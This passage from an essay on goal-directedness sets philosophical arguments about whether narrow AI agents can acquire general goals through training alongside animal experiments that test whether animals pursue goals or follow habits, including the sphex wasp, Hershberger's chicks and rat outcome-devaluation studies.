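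Ngo's argument is more convincing, even by Jebari and Lundborg's own standard that attributing a desire should help with prediction. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict when it will switch on the air conditioning without attributing a desire to it.

Much of this dispute is about wording, though. Both sides expect the same behaviour from a thermostat, so no experiment on one could decide between them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because behavioural measures depend on what their designers assume about goals and agents. The argument seems right about the thermostat but is less persuasive when two descriptions of a system lead us to expect different behaviour.

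One commenter on Ngo's reply contrasted a robot whose code makes it twitch with a robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible before someone destroys it. We would expect the second robot to protect its battery and perhaps to hide. We can mark this difference by saying that only the second robot desires to twitch. If we say that both do, we need another term for the difference, such as Jebari and Lundborg's "productive desire", meaning a desire that can direct behaviour in many different situations. Either usage works if people apply it consistently.

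Jebari and Lundborg also consider whether a machine's desires become more general because it works in the real world rather than on a digital chessboard. For example, an automatic lawnmower might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that such machines have instructions as narrow as the vacuum's, and that very simple instructions can produce a surprising amount of useful behaviour. The mower has far more possibilities in a garden than AlphaZero has on a chessboard, but it can use them only if its goal concerns something like the state of the lawn.

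The choice of words matters more when we ask how a machine could acquire a new desire. If a thermostat already has narrow desires, we can ask whether they could produce broader ones, but if it has none, its first desire can't have come from an earlier one.

### How reward can produce a goal

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that only certain kinds of history give a system a goal. Natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood, so a heart can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin says AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also has a function without being an agent.

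AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right output for each input. For each image, it assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely in future. AlexNet learned to respond selectively to pandas, which would make it an agent under an earlier theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. But its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, so it could never learn to give an answer for the sake of what came later.

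In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a game has two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game, while the right door gives nothing but leads to a room with a chest worth 10 points. A system that learned only which actions give points immediately would always go left.

Butlin explains how a method called Q-learning avoids this mistake. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

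*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero and the system always corrects by the full error. The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 10. The next time it goes through the right door, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9, so its estimate for that door rises to 9 because the door leads to the chest. Its estimate for the left door will never exceed 1, so it goes right.

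Butlin holds that a system comes to have a goal by learning to produce outputs because they contribute to reward over a whole episode, so we can explain its actions by what they tend to bring about. How the system learned is essential. Someone could record the player's moves and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy them. The copy would behave in the same way, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the moves' consequences.

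On this account, a system can have goals that aren't general. Butlin's main example is a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level. Its developers trained it separately on each game, and it lost its ability to play one when they trained it on another.

Butlin's account is far from the open-endedness test, as the grid agents from earlier show. An agent that used Q-learning to fill in a table of moves would have a goal in Butlin's sense, even though it would fail if a fourth column were added. The planner would cope with the fourth column, but if its programmer had given it the map and it had learned nothing, Butlin wouldn't count it as an agent. Butlin acknowledges that the account isn't meant to capture what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual.

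Some reinforcement learners do resemble the planner. Butlin describes an algorithm called R-Max, which learns one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state. It chooses actions by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. If the food moves, an R-Max system has to learn where the reward is now but can keep everything it knows about getting around. Butlin counts both R-Max and Q-learning systems as agents, so the account doesn't distinguish between them, although the difference matters a great deal for generality.

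In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because during training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Developers often train such models further by reinforcement learning. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin has since accepted that many language-model agents are agents but thinks that existing ones probably lack desires.

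### Outcomes that a history has stabilised

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea calls an outcome a task function if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions that affect whether it succeeds. Second, some process must have stabilised the outcome, so that having produced it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. For Shea, this process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or an organism's own survival. An engineer's deliberate design can substitute for such a process.

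Mountain chickadees hide food and later return to it from different starting points and in different conditions. A chickadee that does this has stayed alive partly by finding its food, has probably learned from finding it, and descends from birds that did the same. Survival, learning, and natural selection all support the same outcome, which is finding the hidden food.

Learning can also stabilise behaviour that evolution would select against. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain. Learning has stabilised the lever-pressing, but it does nothing to help the rat survive and puts it at an evolutionary disadvantage. The rat's learning is a much better guide to its goal than its evolution.

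Shea argues that history matters even when an outcome is already robust. He imagines a macaque that lightning creates by chance in a swamp, and that reaches for grapes and eats them. A second macaque, created in the same way, always reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape it sees. Shea argues that nothing makes one right and the other wrong at the moment they come into existence. After some time in the world, the first has fed itself by reaching for grapes and learned from the results, while the second has gained nothing from its reaching. Missing a grape counts as an error only after they have this history.

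If any kind of history of useful effects counts, too many things will have one. Larry Wright proposed a broader definition, under which a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Critics pointed out that a leaking gas hose would then have the function of leaking if the gas poisoned everyone who came to repair it. Shea avoids this problem by accepting only a short list of stabilising processes.

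Shea's account doesn't require a general goal either. Shea considers requiring a system to reach the outcome by several different means, but decides against it. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions can have the task function of getting a seed into a gap in the forest, as long as it responds to different cues about the season. Even the frog's automatic tongue snap can in principle qualify, although the frog starves when the flies stop moving. The account does help in stating the goal, because it gives a reason to say that the frog's snap is for catching food and that snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake.

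### Can a narrow agent make itself general?

A program with a narrow objective might become much more intelligent. Could it turn itself into a general agent in the process? The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes. Jebari and Lundborg argue that a narrow agent cannot become general by itself:

1. Beliefs aim to fit the world, while desires aim to make the world fit them.
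2. The world can therefore confirm a belief, but it can't reinforce a desire. Someone who believes that it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking out of the window won't make them want rain unless they already want something connected with it.
3. Without outside influence, an agent can therefore get new desires only from desires it already has.
4. A desire that comes from another desire is never more productive than its source.
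5. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
6. So a narrow agent can't make itself general, however intelligent it becomes.

AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can make it want to move a certain pawn, but not the other way round. Similarly, an agent that wants paper clips can come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess, if it thinks that winning would get it more paper clips. AlphaZero has no desire that could lead it to want paper clips, no matter how much better it gets at chess.

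The fourth step looks like the boldest, but it is close to being true by definition. If a desire to move a pawn comes from a desire to win, then whenever the agent is trying to move the pawn, its desire to win is also directing its behaviour. (Gustafsson's measure of diversity could still give the source a lower score, but this is a fault in the measure.)

The exception is a desire that persists after the desire it came from is gone. Suppose a man starts saving money to buy a sloop, loses interest in boats, and goes on saving. His desire for money now directs him in situations where the desire for a sloop never would have. He acquired this new desire through years of saving, not by reasoning his way to it.

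### What training changes

Ngo's reply to Jebari and Lundborg depends on a similar distinction. An agent can acquire a desire by working out how to satisfy an old one, which produces instrumental subgoals, or by being modified itself. Before training, a program that will play StarCraft has no desires. After an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the program's parameters, has modified it, the program has a desire to win, whether or not that desire is productive. It can't have derived this desire from an earlier one. Ngo points out that step 3 leads to a regress if it covers every case, because no agent could ever have acquired its first desire in any domain.

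Jebari and Lundborg answer the regress by allowing outside influences, such as a programmer, to supply desires. Whether training counts as an outside influence depends on whether the optimiser is part of the agent. If the agent is only the policy that chooses moves, training is an outside influence and their argument is unaffected. But if the agent also includes the optimiser, an agent that began with no general goals could develop them through its own workings. AI researchers describe agents in both ways, and Ngo thinks the choice between them is arbitrary. The choice makes no difference to what the trained system does.

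They could also say that a policy combined with an optimiser is already a general agent, since the optimiser can improve the policy in all sorts of circumstances. But Bostrom's example was an evolutionary search, which is itself an optimiser. If so, Bostrom would not have been describing a narrow agent that became general, and their argument would not apply to his example. Ngo also thinks it's a stretch to call a simple, blind process a general agent just because it can produce one.

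Natural selection produced dogs and people from much simpler organisms, but Jebari and Lundborg argue that this isn't a counterexample because the organisms didn't make themselves more general. Selection pressure acted from outside, rather like a programmer, on organisms that varied at random, and the process took billions of years. They accept that artificial evolution could in principle make an AI more general without human involvement, but say it is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it.

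This reply is consistent, but it makes their conclusion much weaker in practice. They call their analysis "good news from an AI risk perspective" because they think people can monitor and limit the creation of general agents. But an outside process such as training can make a narrow system general without anyone intending it, and training is much faster than evolution. Their argument rules out a narrow program that reasons its way to general goals, but it gives no assurance about what goals the program will have after its next round of training.

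### Systems trained on many tasks

If we count training as part of the system, the third step fails for systems that developers train on many tasks, and the second step fails with it. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning is a way for feedback from an environment to give a system goals it didn't have before. If we instead treat training as an outside influence, both steps can hold, but they apply only while nobody is training the system.

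Jebari and Lundborg's argument was stronger when AlphaZero was the obvious example. They contrast an animal's pain, which teaches it to avoid many harmful things, with the feedback a chess program gets for losing, which concerns only chess. They say engineers would have to give the program new loss functions, the formulas that score its mistakes, to teach it Tetris. That contrast is much weaker when developers train one network on chess, programming and customer service, because feedback on each task changes a network that the other tasks also use.

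A user can still give a trained language-model agent a new end, such as buying a cinema ticket, by typing a sentence. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the agent already wanted to do what users asked, and that its desire to buy the ticket comes from that. This preserves the third step, but a desire to do whatever users ask is extremely productive, so the agent was never narrow. It would be more like their Iron Ore AI, whose goal was broad before anyone noticed. They thought that only someone who wanted a general agent would build such a machine, but many AI developers do want one.

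Training on many tasks may not produce general goals. A network trained on all 9,216 arrangements of the three by three grid could learn a table of moves or learn to search a map for the food, and either would earn full reward. Larger and more varied sets of tasks probably favour searching, because a table soon becomes too big for the network to hold. Human evolution also offers a precedent for goals that extend beyond the conditions that produced them. Ngo notes that some people try to influence what happens centuries from now, although natural selection never favoured caring about anything so distant.

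Even so, knowing how developers trained the network doesn't tell us which of the two it learned. To find out, someone would have to add the fourth column and see whether the network still found the food.

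## Blocking the usual method: what animals do

Experimenters can change an animal's surroundings, much as someone could add a fourth column to the grid. They find the animal's usual route to food or shelter, block it, leave another route open, and see whether the animal takes it.

An observer may need an experiment just to find out which method an animal normally uses. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour, mostly in the wild), wanted to know how a digger wasp finds her way back to her nest. *Cognitive ethology* describes how he moved a ring of pine cones that had surrounded the nest, which showed that the wasp had learned the nest's position in relation to the cones. Hiding the entrance under a leaf but leaving the cones in place might not block anything the wasp relied on. One trial isn't enough, either. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) warns that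 nobody can interpret a single episode, and that an observer has to study whole classes of situations in which the animal behaves in a certain way.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that part of having a goal is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. In his account, published in 1977, a goal-directed system also has persistence, which means that it continues towards its end after a disturbance by adjusting to compensate. Okasha traces this account to Gerd Sommerhoff and to the cyberneticists of the 1940s, who studied how machines and animals control themselves by feedback.

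Nagel's example is the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. People produce more urine soon after drinking a litre of water, and less after sweating all afternoon. Nobody has to intend this. Nagel wanted an account that would cover people, organisms that can't have intentions, and machines.

A marble in a bowl is a problem for the account, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it. Nagel therefore added a condition called orthogonality. Roughly, the part of a system that compensates must be able to vary independently of the part that is disturbed. A person's kidneys could produce a lot of urine or a little at any given level of water in the blood, and a hormone connects the two. In people who lack the hormone, the kidneys keep producing a lot of urine even when the body is short of water. The marble doesn't meet the condition,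 because its position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, and holds that no version of the theory has both excluded the marble and solved the theory's other problems.

Blocking the marble's route is a simpler way to rule it out as having a general goal. If someone glues a cupped strip of card to the side of the bowl, the marble rolls into the cup and stays there, even though the way around is open.

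An animal can have a lot of persistence and very little plasticity. When a predator approaches, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the intruder away from her young. Okasha reports that Carolyn Ristau found the display highly sensitive to where the predator was and how it moved, and concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. The plover adjusts the display well, but it is only one method. Scrub jays have more than one way to keep the food they hide. If other birds are watching, they may put off hiding it or choose a place the others can't see. But a jay could have inherited both methods, in which case it would resemble the table agent.

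### Animals that keep to a procedure

When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back. In a 1938 study, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away while a goose was doing this. She finished drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, much as the harvesting arm closes its gripper on air, but she stopped making the small sideways movements that normally keep a wobbling egg on course. Only the sideways movements, then, depended on the egg still being there.

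This doesn't show that the goose has no interest in getting the egg back. She may be unable to stop a pull once it has started, as a person may be unable to stop a sneeze. A better trial would use an egg she can see but can't roll with her bill, perhaps because it lies in a rut, and would leave her free to use her feet.

Beavers seem to want a pond that doesn't leak. In the 1960s, the Swedish ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to captive beavers, and they piled building material against the loudspeaker, although no water was escaping there. That suggests a rule such as "build where you hear running water", which works well on a river because a noisy spot in a dam is usually a leak. But a beaver that wanted a deep pond might also use noise to find leaks, and so make the same mistake. A silent leak is a better test, because a beaver following the rule would have no reason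 to act, while one that cares about the pond should notice the water falling and look for the hole. Observers have seen beavers plug pipes that drained a pond quietly, so they probably respond to more than noise.

The digger wasp is the most famous animal of this kind, but the evidence about it is mixed. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, and goes inside briefly before pulling it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that one wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett retold the story for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

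Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did repeat the trial forty times on one wasp, and the others he tested in her colony were just as stubborn. In a second colony of the same species, though, the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 book that gave another result of this kind in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty repeats, but he left that result out.

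George and Elizabeth Peckham, the ethologists Baerends and Teschner, and Jane Brockmann all ran the trial again, and Keijzer collected their results:

| Who ran the trial | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one species | Forty repeats by one wasp; two or three in another colony |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | One wasp on three days | Went straight in after about four repeats on two days and seven on the last |
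| Baerends, 1941 | A species that hunts caterpillars | Up to twenty repeats, then a change |
| Teschner, 1959 | A related species | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times; 10 broke off and went straight in |

Brockmann's study is the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen spots, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Of the wasps not in the table, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. So some wasps get stuck and others don't, which testing a single wasp could not have shown.

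There are also practical reasons for going back inside. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so a wasp that skipped it would need another way of turning. Brockmann thought that prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so putting it back in position is worth the effort. It is also hard to call the repetition a failure, because hardly anything in a wasp's normal life moves a cricket forty times, and the old method would have worked as soon as the experimenter left the cricket alone.

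Teschner's wasp number 91 faced a more useful version of the trial, one he had not set up. Her nest was on a steep slope, and six times the caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the opening, and held it back with her legs while she turned. This got the caterpillar into the burrow. It happened only once, and we don't know how many other wasps on slopes found something similar by accident. But anyone who uses Fabre's stubborn wasp as evidence about wasps in general should also mention number 91.

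### Animals that change their method

Rats that learn a maze using one kind of movement can get through it using another. In a 1930 study, D. A. MacFarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food. He then put in a floor, so they had to run. They hesitated when they first felt the floor, then went to the food with few mistakes. Swimming and running use the muscles differently, so the rats can't have learned only a chain of muscle movements, each setting off the next.

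This is a real but modest change of means, because the rats already knew how to run and took the same turns as before. An agent that had stored "left, right, right" could do as well if it could carry out those turns both in water and on land. To test whether the rats knew more than the turns, an experimenter would have to close a passage they had used and leave a different route open.

Bumblebees have gone a little further, on a task that evolution is very unlikely to have prepared them for. In 2017, Loukola and colleagues rewarded bees with sugar water for moving a small ball to the centre of a platform. Some bees first watched a trained bee, which always moved the farthest of three balls from the centre because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When these bees had their turn, all three balls were loose, and the bees usually moved the one nearest the centre, even when it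 was a different colour from the ball they had seen moved.

A bee that only copied what it saw would have gone for the farthest ball. These bees had apparently learned that a ball at the centre brings sugar, and they got one there with less work. But a bee may have learned to approach the centre, run into the nearest ball on its way, and learned only to push a ball there. Even that is broader than the demonstration, because it leaves open which ball to push and which path to take. To test whether the bees would do anything other than push, a trial could offer them a ball set in a groove so that they can only pull it.

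Land hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens with empty snail shells. Photographs posted online show crabs using bottle caps, broken glass and other litter instead. These crabs may have inherited a routine that happens to fit such objects, such as "climb into anything hollow that is the right size and light enough to carry". A crab with this loose trigger would use many kinds of objects that its ancestors never met, but it would still have only one method.

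The number of different objects is therefore weak evidence of a general goal, since they are all hollow. Suppose the only caps available have a hole in the top that leaves the crab's abdomen exposed. These caps still fit the trigger, but they don't shelter the crab. If the crab could feel the hole but moved in and stayed anyway, that would be evidence against a general goal of being sheltered. If it rejected every damaged cap, it might just have a stricter trigger. If it plugged the hole with seaweed, that would be much stronger evidence of a general goal than any number of crabs living in bottle caps.

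### A detour without a plan

*Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, seems to pass this test easily. If something blocks a *Portia*'s path to its prey, the spider seems to scan the ground carefully, then takes a detour, even if it loses sight of the prey. It appears to have worked out a route.

Okasha, following a 2011 account by Barrett, reports that experiments found no planning. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by whether it can see horizontal lines, and in ordinary surroundings this rule leads it to the prey by the most direct route. Much of what we would otherwise credit to the spider is therefore due to its surroundings. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would make it harder to understand how the spider hunts.

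That seems right about the planning, but it is less clear that it rules out a goal. A driver who follows signs to a hospital is also using a simple rule and may not know the route, but she still wants to get to the hospital. We would find that out if the signs stopped and she asked someone the way. A similar test for the spider would use a set of horizontal lines that leads to a dead end, beside a path without lines that reaches the prey. If the spider kept returning to the dead end, the rule would explain everything it did. If it tried the path without lines after a few failures, the rule would be only one of its methods.

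Getting round an obstacle is weak evidence of a general goal when a single rule would get the animal round every obstacle in the trial. The experimenter has to guess what that rule might be and then build a layout in which following it would fail.

### Walking away from food

Taking this idea to its extreme can produce failures that are just as hard to interpret. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested forty hungry chicks, only a few days old, in a runway where some had to walk away from a familiar food cup to reach it. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction.

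For twenty of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. Suppose the gap between chick and cup is *d*, and the chick walks a distance *s*:

- Walking towards the cup: new gap = *d* − *s* + 2*s* = *d* + *s*
- Walking away from the cup: new gap = *d* + *s* − 2*s* = *d* − *s*

A chick that started 7.6 centimetres from the cup could therefore reach it by walking 7.6 centimetres the other way, and running at the cup only drove it off. For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so walking towards it worked but took twice the distance. In half of each group only the cup moved, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, with a minute for each. These are the percentages of successful trials:

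| What moved | Chick had to walk away | Chick had to walk towards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |

With the motor off, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks could recognise the cup and walk to it.

The averages don't show that nine of the ten chicks that had to walk away when only the cup moved at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point, 53 centimetres away. They had learned to head for a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked where they and the cup would meet, and then to turn and eat. With practice they got worse. They began to turn too soon, and the cup sped away. Some began to walk away from the cup, peck at the wall, and then suddenly lunge at the cup, as if it were prey they could catch off guard.

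When everything in view moved, half of the chicks never got beyond the nearest starting point. But chick number 3 learned to stand sideways with its head up, so that it wasn't looking at the cup, and sidestep until the tape above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it put its head down and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials.

Hershberger's experiment tested William Powers's theory that animals act by negative feedback, which means they keep making whatever movement reduces the difference between what they see and what they are aiming to see. It was not designed to find out whether chicks want food. Reversing the effect of the chick's movements makes each correction increase the error, so the theory predicts that the chick will chase the cup away. This usually happened, and the mechanism that makes a chick persistent in an ordinary farmyard made it fail in the runway.

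A person on a bicycle whose handlebars steer the wrong way will also fall off, however much she wants to cross the yard. We know she wants to cross it because she gets off and walks. The chicks had no other method like this to switch to, except for the trick that number 3 discovered.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that it depends on both. To them, a chick that keeps approaching food when this drives the food away doesn't seem to be acting on a belief about how to get it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they answer Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff's objection that the chicks did get food about 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup works.

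Heyes and Dickinson reply with an experiment on a pigeon. A small light had always come on before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then changed the arrangement so that pecking at the light cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked and got nothing, until the light stopped being a signal for food and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon had stopped, the food returned, the light became a signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials. A failure to notice that holding back worked can't explain the pecking, because the food the pigeon got by holding back is what started it pecking again.

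The reply is convincing about the pigeon. Allen and Bekoff's figure for the chicks supports their case less than it seems to, because the chicks mostly succeeded by moving away. Those successes could support a belief that approaching works, but only if a chick couldn't tell which of its movements had brought it to the food. But chicks sometimes snatched a beakful as the cup moved away, so approaching wasn't completely useless.

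Chicks may also be unable to treat approach as one option among several. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching so they never approached or pecked at food or water. The chicks still went up to a lit key and made feeding or drinking movements when it signalled food or water, but not when it signalled sand. If approach is innate, a trial that punishes it tests a chick's ability to suppress approach at least as much as its desire for food.

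Allen and Bekoff also complained that experiments of this kind take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answer that evolution has already made unthinking behaviour look rational in those surroundings, so only an experiment that breaks the usual connections can distinguish unthinking behaviour from rational behaviour. The beavers support them, because watching beavers on a river where every leak makes a noise would reveal little about the role of noise. But the experiment has to block the usual method without blocking almost every other method too. MacFarlane's floor made swimming useless but left the rats in control of their legs, whereas Hershberger's runway interfered with walking towards something, which a chick needs for almost any method of getting food.

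### What was the salmon looking for?

Even when an animal changes its method, an observer still has to say what its goal was. Salmon return from the sea to the stream where they hatched, and Okasha asks about a salmon whose stream has dried up. We would like to say that it is trying to reach the stream, but it never will because the stream no longer exists. If a goal is just the end that a system reaches by various routes despite disturbances, this salmon either has no goal or has the goal of arriving wherever it happens to stop.

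A defender of Nagel could appeal to what the salmon would have done if the stream had been flowing. It would have swum up the stream, but it would also have reached water with a familiar smell and a place to breed, so this answer fits at least three goals. Someone could separate two of them by running water with the same smell down a different channel. If the salmon followed that water, that would be evidence that its goal was the smell rather than the place, unless it was only using the smell to find the place. A further trial could test that, but would leave another pair of goals unseparated. Okasha concludes that a system's behaviour leaves its goal "heavily underdetermined".

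Nagel's two properties also fit people badly. Someone whose first attempt fails may try another way, but she may equally give up or decide she wants something else. Okasha thinks we count human actions as goal-directed because a mental representation of the goal produces them, and that people don't have to behave the way a body does when it regulates its water.

Blocking an animal's usual route can still help us tell whether it has a goal. Okasha points out that how we can tell whether something has a goal is a different question from what it is to have one. The salmon example is an objection to defining goals by behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of them.

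Okasha suggests that a better account may be that the animal has an inner state representing the goal, compares this state with how things are, and acts to reduce the difference. The representation needn't be conscious. A salmon might carry a record of how its home water smelled when it was young, and compare it with the water it is swimming in. Such a record can outlast the stream, which explains how a salmon can look for something that isn't there. It would also help to narrow down the goal, because a record of a smell differs from a record of a place, even if both lead the fish up the same river.

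It is also hard to say what makes an inner state a representation. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, notes that ridges in the sand under shallow water correspond to the direction of the waves, but nobody thinks the seabed has a mind, so correspondence alone isn't enough. One stricter proposal is that the state must also control behaviour. The metal coil of a thermostat meets this condition, since its tension corresponds to the temperature and switches the heating. Allen considers a still stricter requirement, that the system must be able to tell when the state is misleading. A thermostat can't do this. If someone bends the coil by hand, the heating switches just as it would if the temperature had changed.

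Some monkeys may be able to tell the difference between not seeing anyone watching and not being watched. Allen describes male vervet monkeys that were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. The mothers could see through the mirror, and afterwards they were aggressive towards males that had behaved badly. After only a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it is what we might expect if the males had noticed the difference.

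We could learn what an animal is after from an inner representation, but not how many ways it has of getting it. A salmon could have a perfect record of its home stream and still have only one way to reach it, swimming towards the smell. Similarly, a rat could have a record of the food at the end of a maze but take the turns out of habit. An experimenter can test whether the rat's running still depends on the food by putting the rat off the food and leaving the maze unchanged.

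## Changing what the outcome is worth

Making a rat averse to its food can help show whether it acts because it wants the food. Blocking its route isn't enough, because an animal may switch from one method to another without wanting what either produces. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Experimenters then made some of the rats ill to give them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When these rats went back to the levers, and no pellets came, they still pressed the correct lever for each signal as much as rats that liked the pellets.

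A blocked passage can also be a signal. A rat that has learned to turn left at an open door and right at a closed one will get around the closed door whether or not it wants what is on the other side.

### Dickinson's two criteria

Okasha discusses two criteria that Anthony Dickinson proposed in 2001 for distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits. A goal-directed action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the goal criterion) and on whether the action causes the outcome (the instrumental criterion). A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there before, whatever the outcome is worth now.

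People have habits of this kind. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, repeats a story from a diary study about a man who meant to get the car out. On the way to the garage, he stopped in the back porch and put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket, although he had no plans to garden.

### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the goal criterion by outcome devaluation, which means making a reward unattractive and checking whether the behaviour that earned it declines. They ran two experiments with the same steps:

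1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
3. All the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.
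4. Later, the experimenters let the rats earn food again, to check that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had an aversion to something they had eaten, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) adds that the rats acquired the aversion away from the lever, so they had no reason to connect the illness with the box or with pressing.

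The rats didn't stop pressing altogether. Dickinson suspected the remaining presses were habit. If so, a single rat's pressing can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla got a more specific result in 1985. They trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning sugar solution and the other earning food pellets. They then paired one of these foods with a mild toxin. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food but kept doing the other, so they must have learned which action produced which food. "Get food" is therefore too broad a description of their goal, because a rat that has come to dislike pellets still works for sugar.

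### Why the test has no food

If the lever had still delivered food during the test, a rat acting purely on habit could have produced the same result. It would have pressed the lever, tasted the food it now found disgusting, and pressed less the next time.

An early experiment from Edward Tolman's laboratory has this weakness. Rats found bran mash at the end of a maze on their first nine runs and sunflower seeds on the tenth, then ran more slowly on the eleventh. Tolman concluded that they had expected bran mash. But the disappointing seeds could also have weakened the habit of running directly.

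In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the other rats when pressing earned no food, but less when it earned pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the test with food might have concluded that the rats had been pressing for the pellets all along.

### Stored values and predictions

A small calculation shows why the two tests can differ. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers a pellet and that eating the pellet is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9 for a reward one step away, pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One kind of system stores this number and corrects it by a temporal-difference update, which uses the same error as the game with two doors:

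*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is being in the box by the lever, *a* is pressing, *s*′ is having a pellet in the tray and *a*′ is eating it. *R* is 0, because the press itself brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the stored value of pressing, *Q*(*s*, *a*). The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that the system corrects each time. It was 1 in the game with two doors.

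Suppose the system learns in another room that pellets have become worthless. Its value for eating one drops to 0, but its value for pressing stays at 0.9 because it updates that value only after a press. A system that predicts outcomes, as R-Max does, stores what pressing leads to separately from what a pellet is worth, so it can calculate 0.9 × 0 = 0 before pressing the lever.

Researchers call learning with stored values model-free and learning with predictions model-based, though *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* says there is much confusion about what the terms imply. Shea (2008) describes the same difference in animals. A habit system needs considerable experience of not getting a reward before it adjusts, while an immediate response to devaluation indicates goal-directed control.

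An empty tray is also feedback, so the agent can learn something even in the test without food. The table shows the value of pressing before and after one press, with α at 0.5. It assumes that the predicting system halves its estimated chance of a pellet when none arrives.

| System | Pellets | Before pressing | After a press with no pellet | After a press with a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still good | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
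| Stored values | Worthless | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
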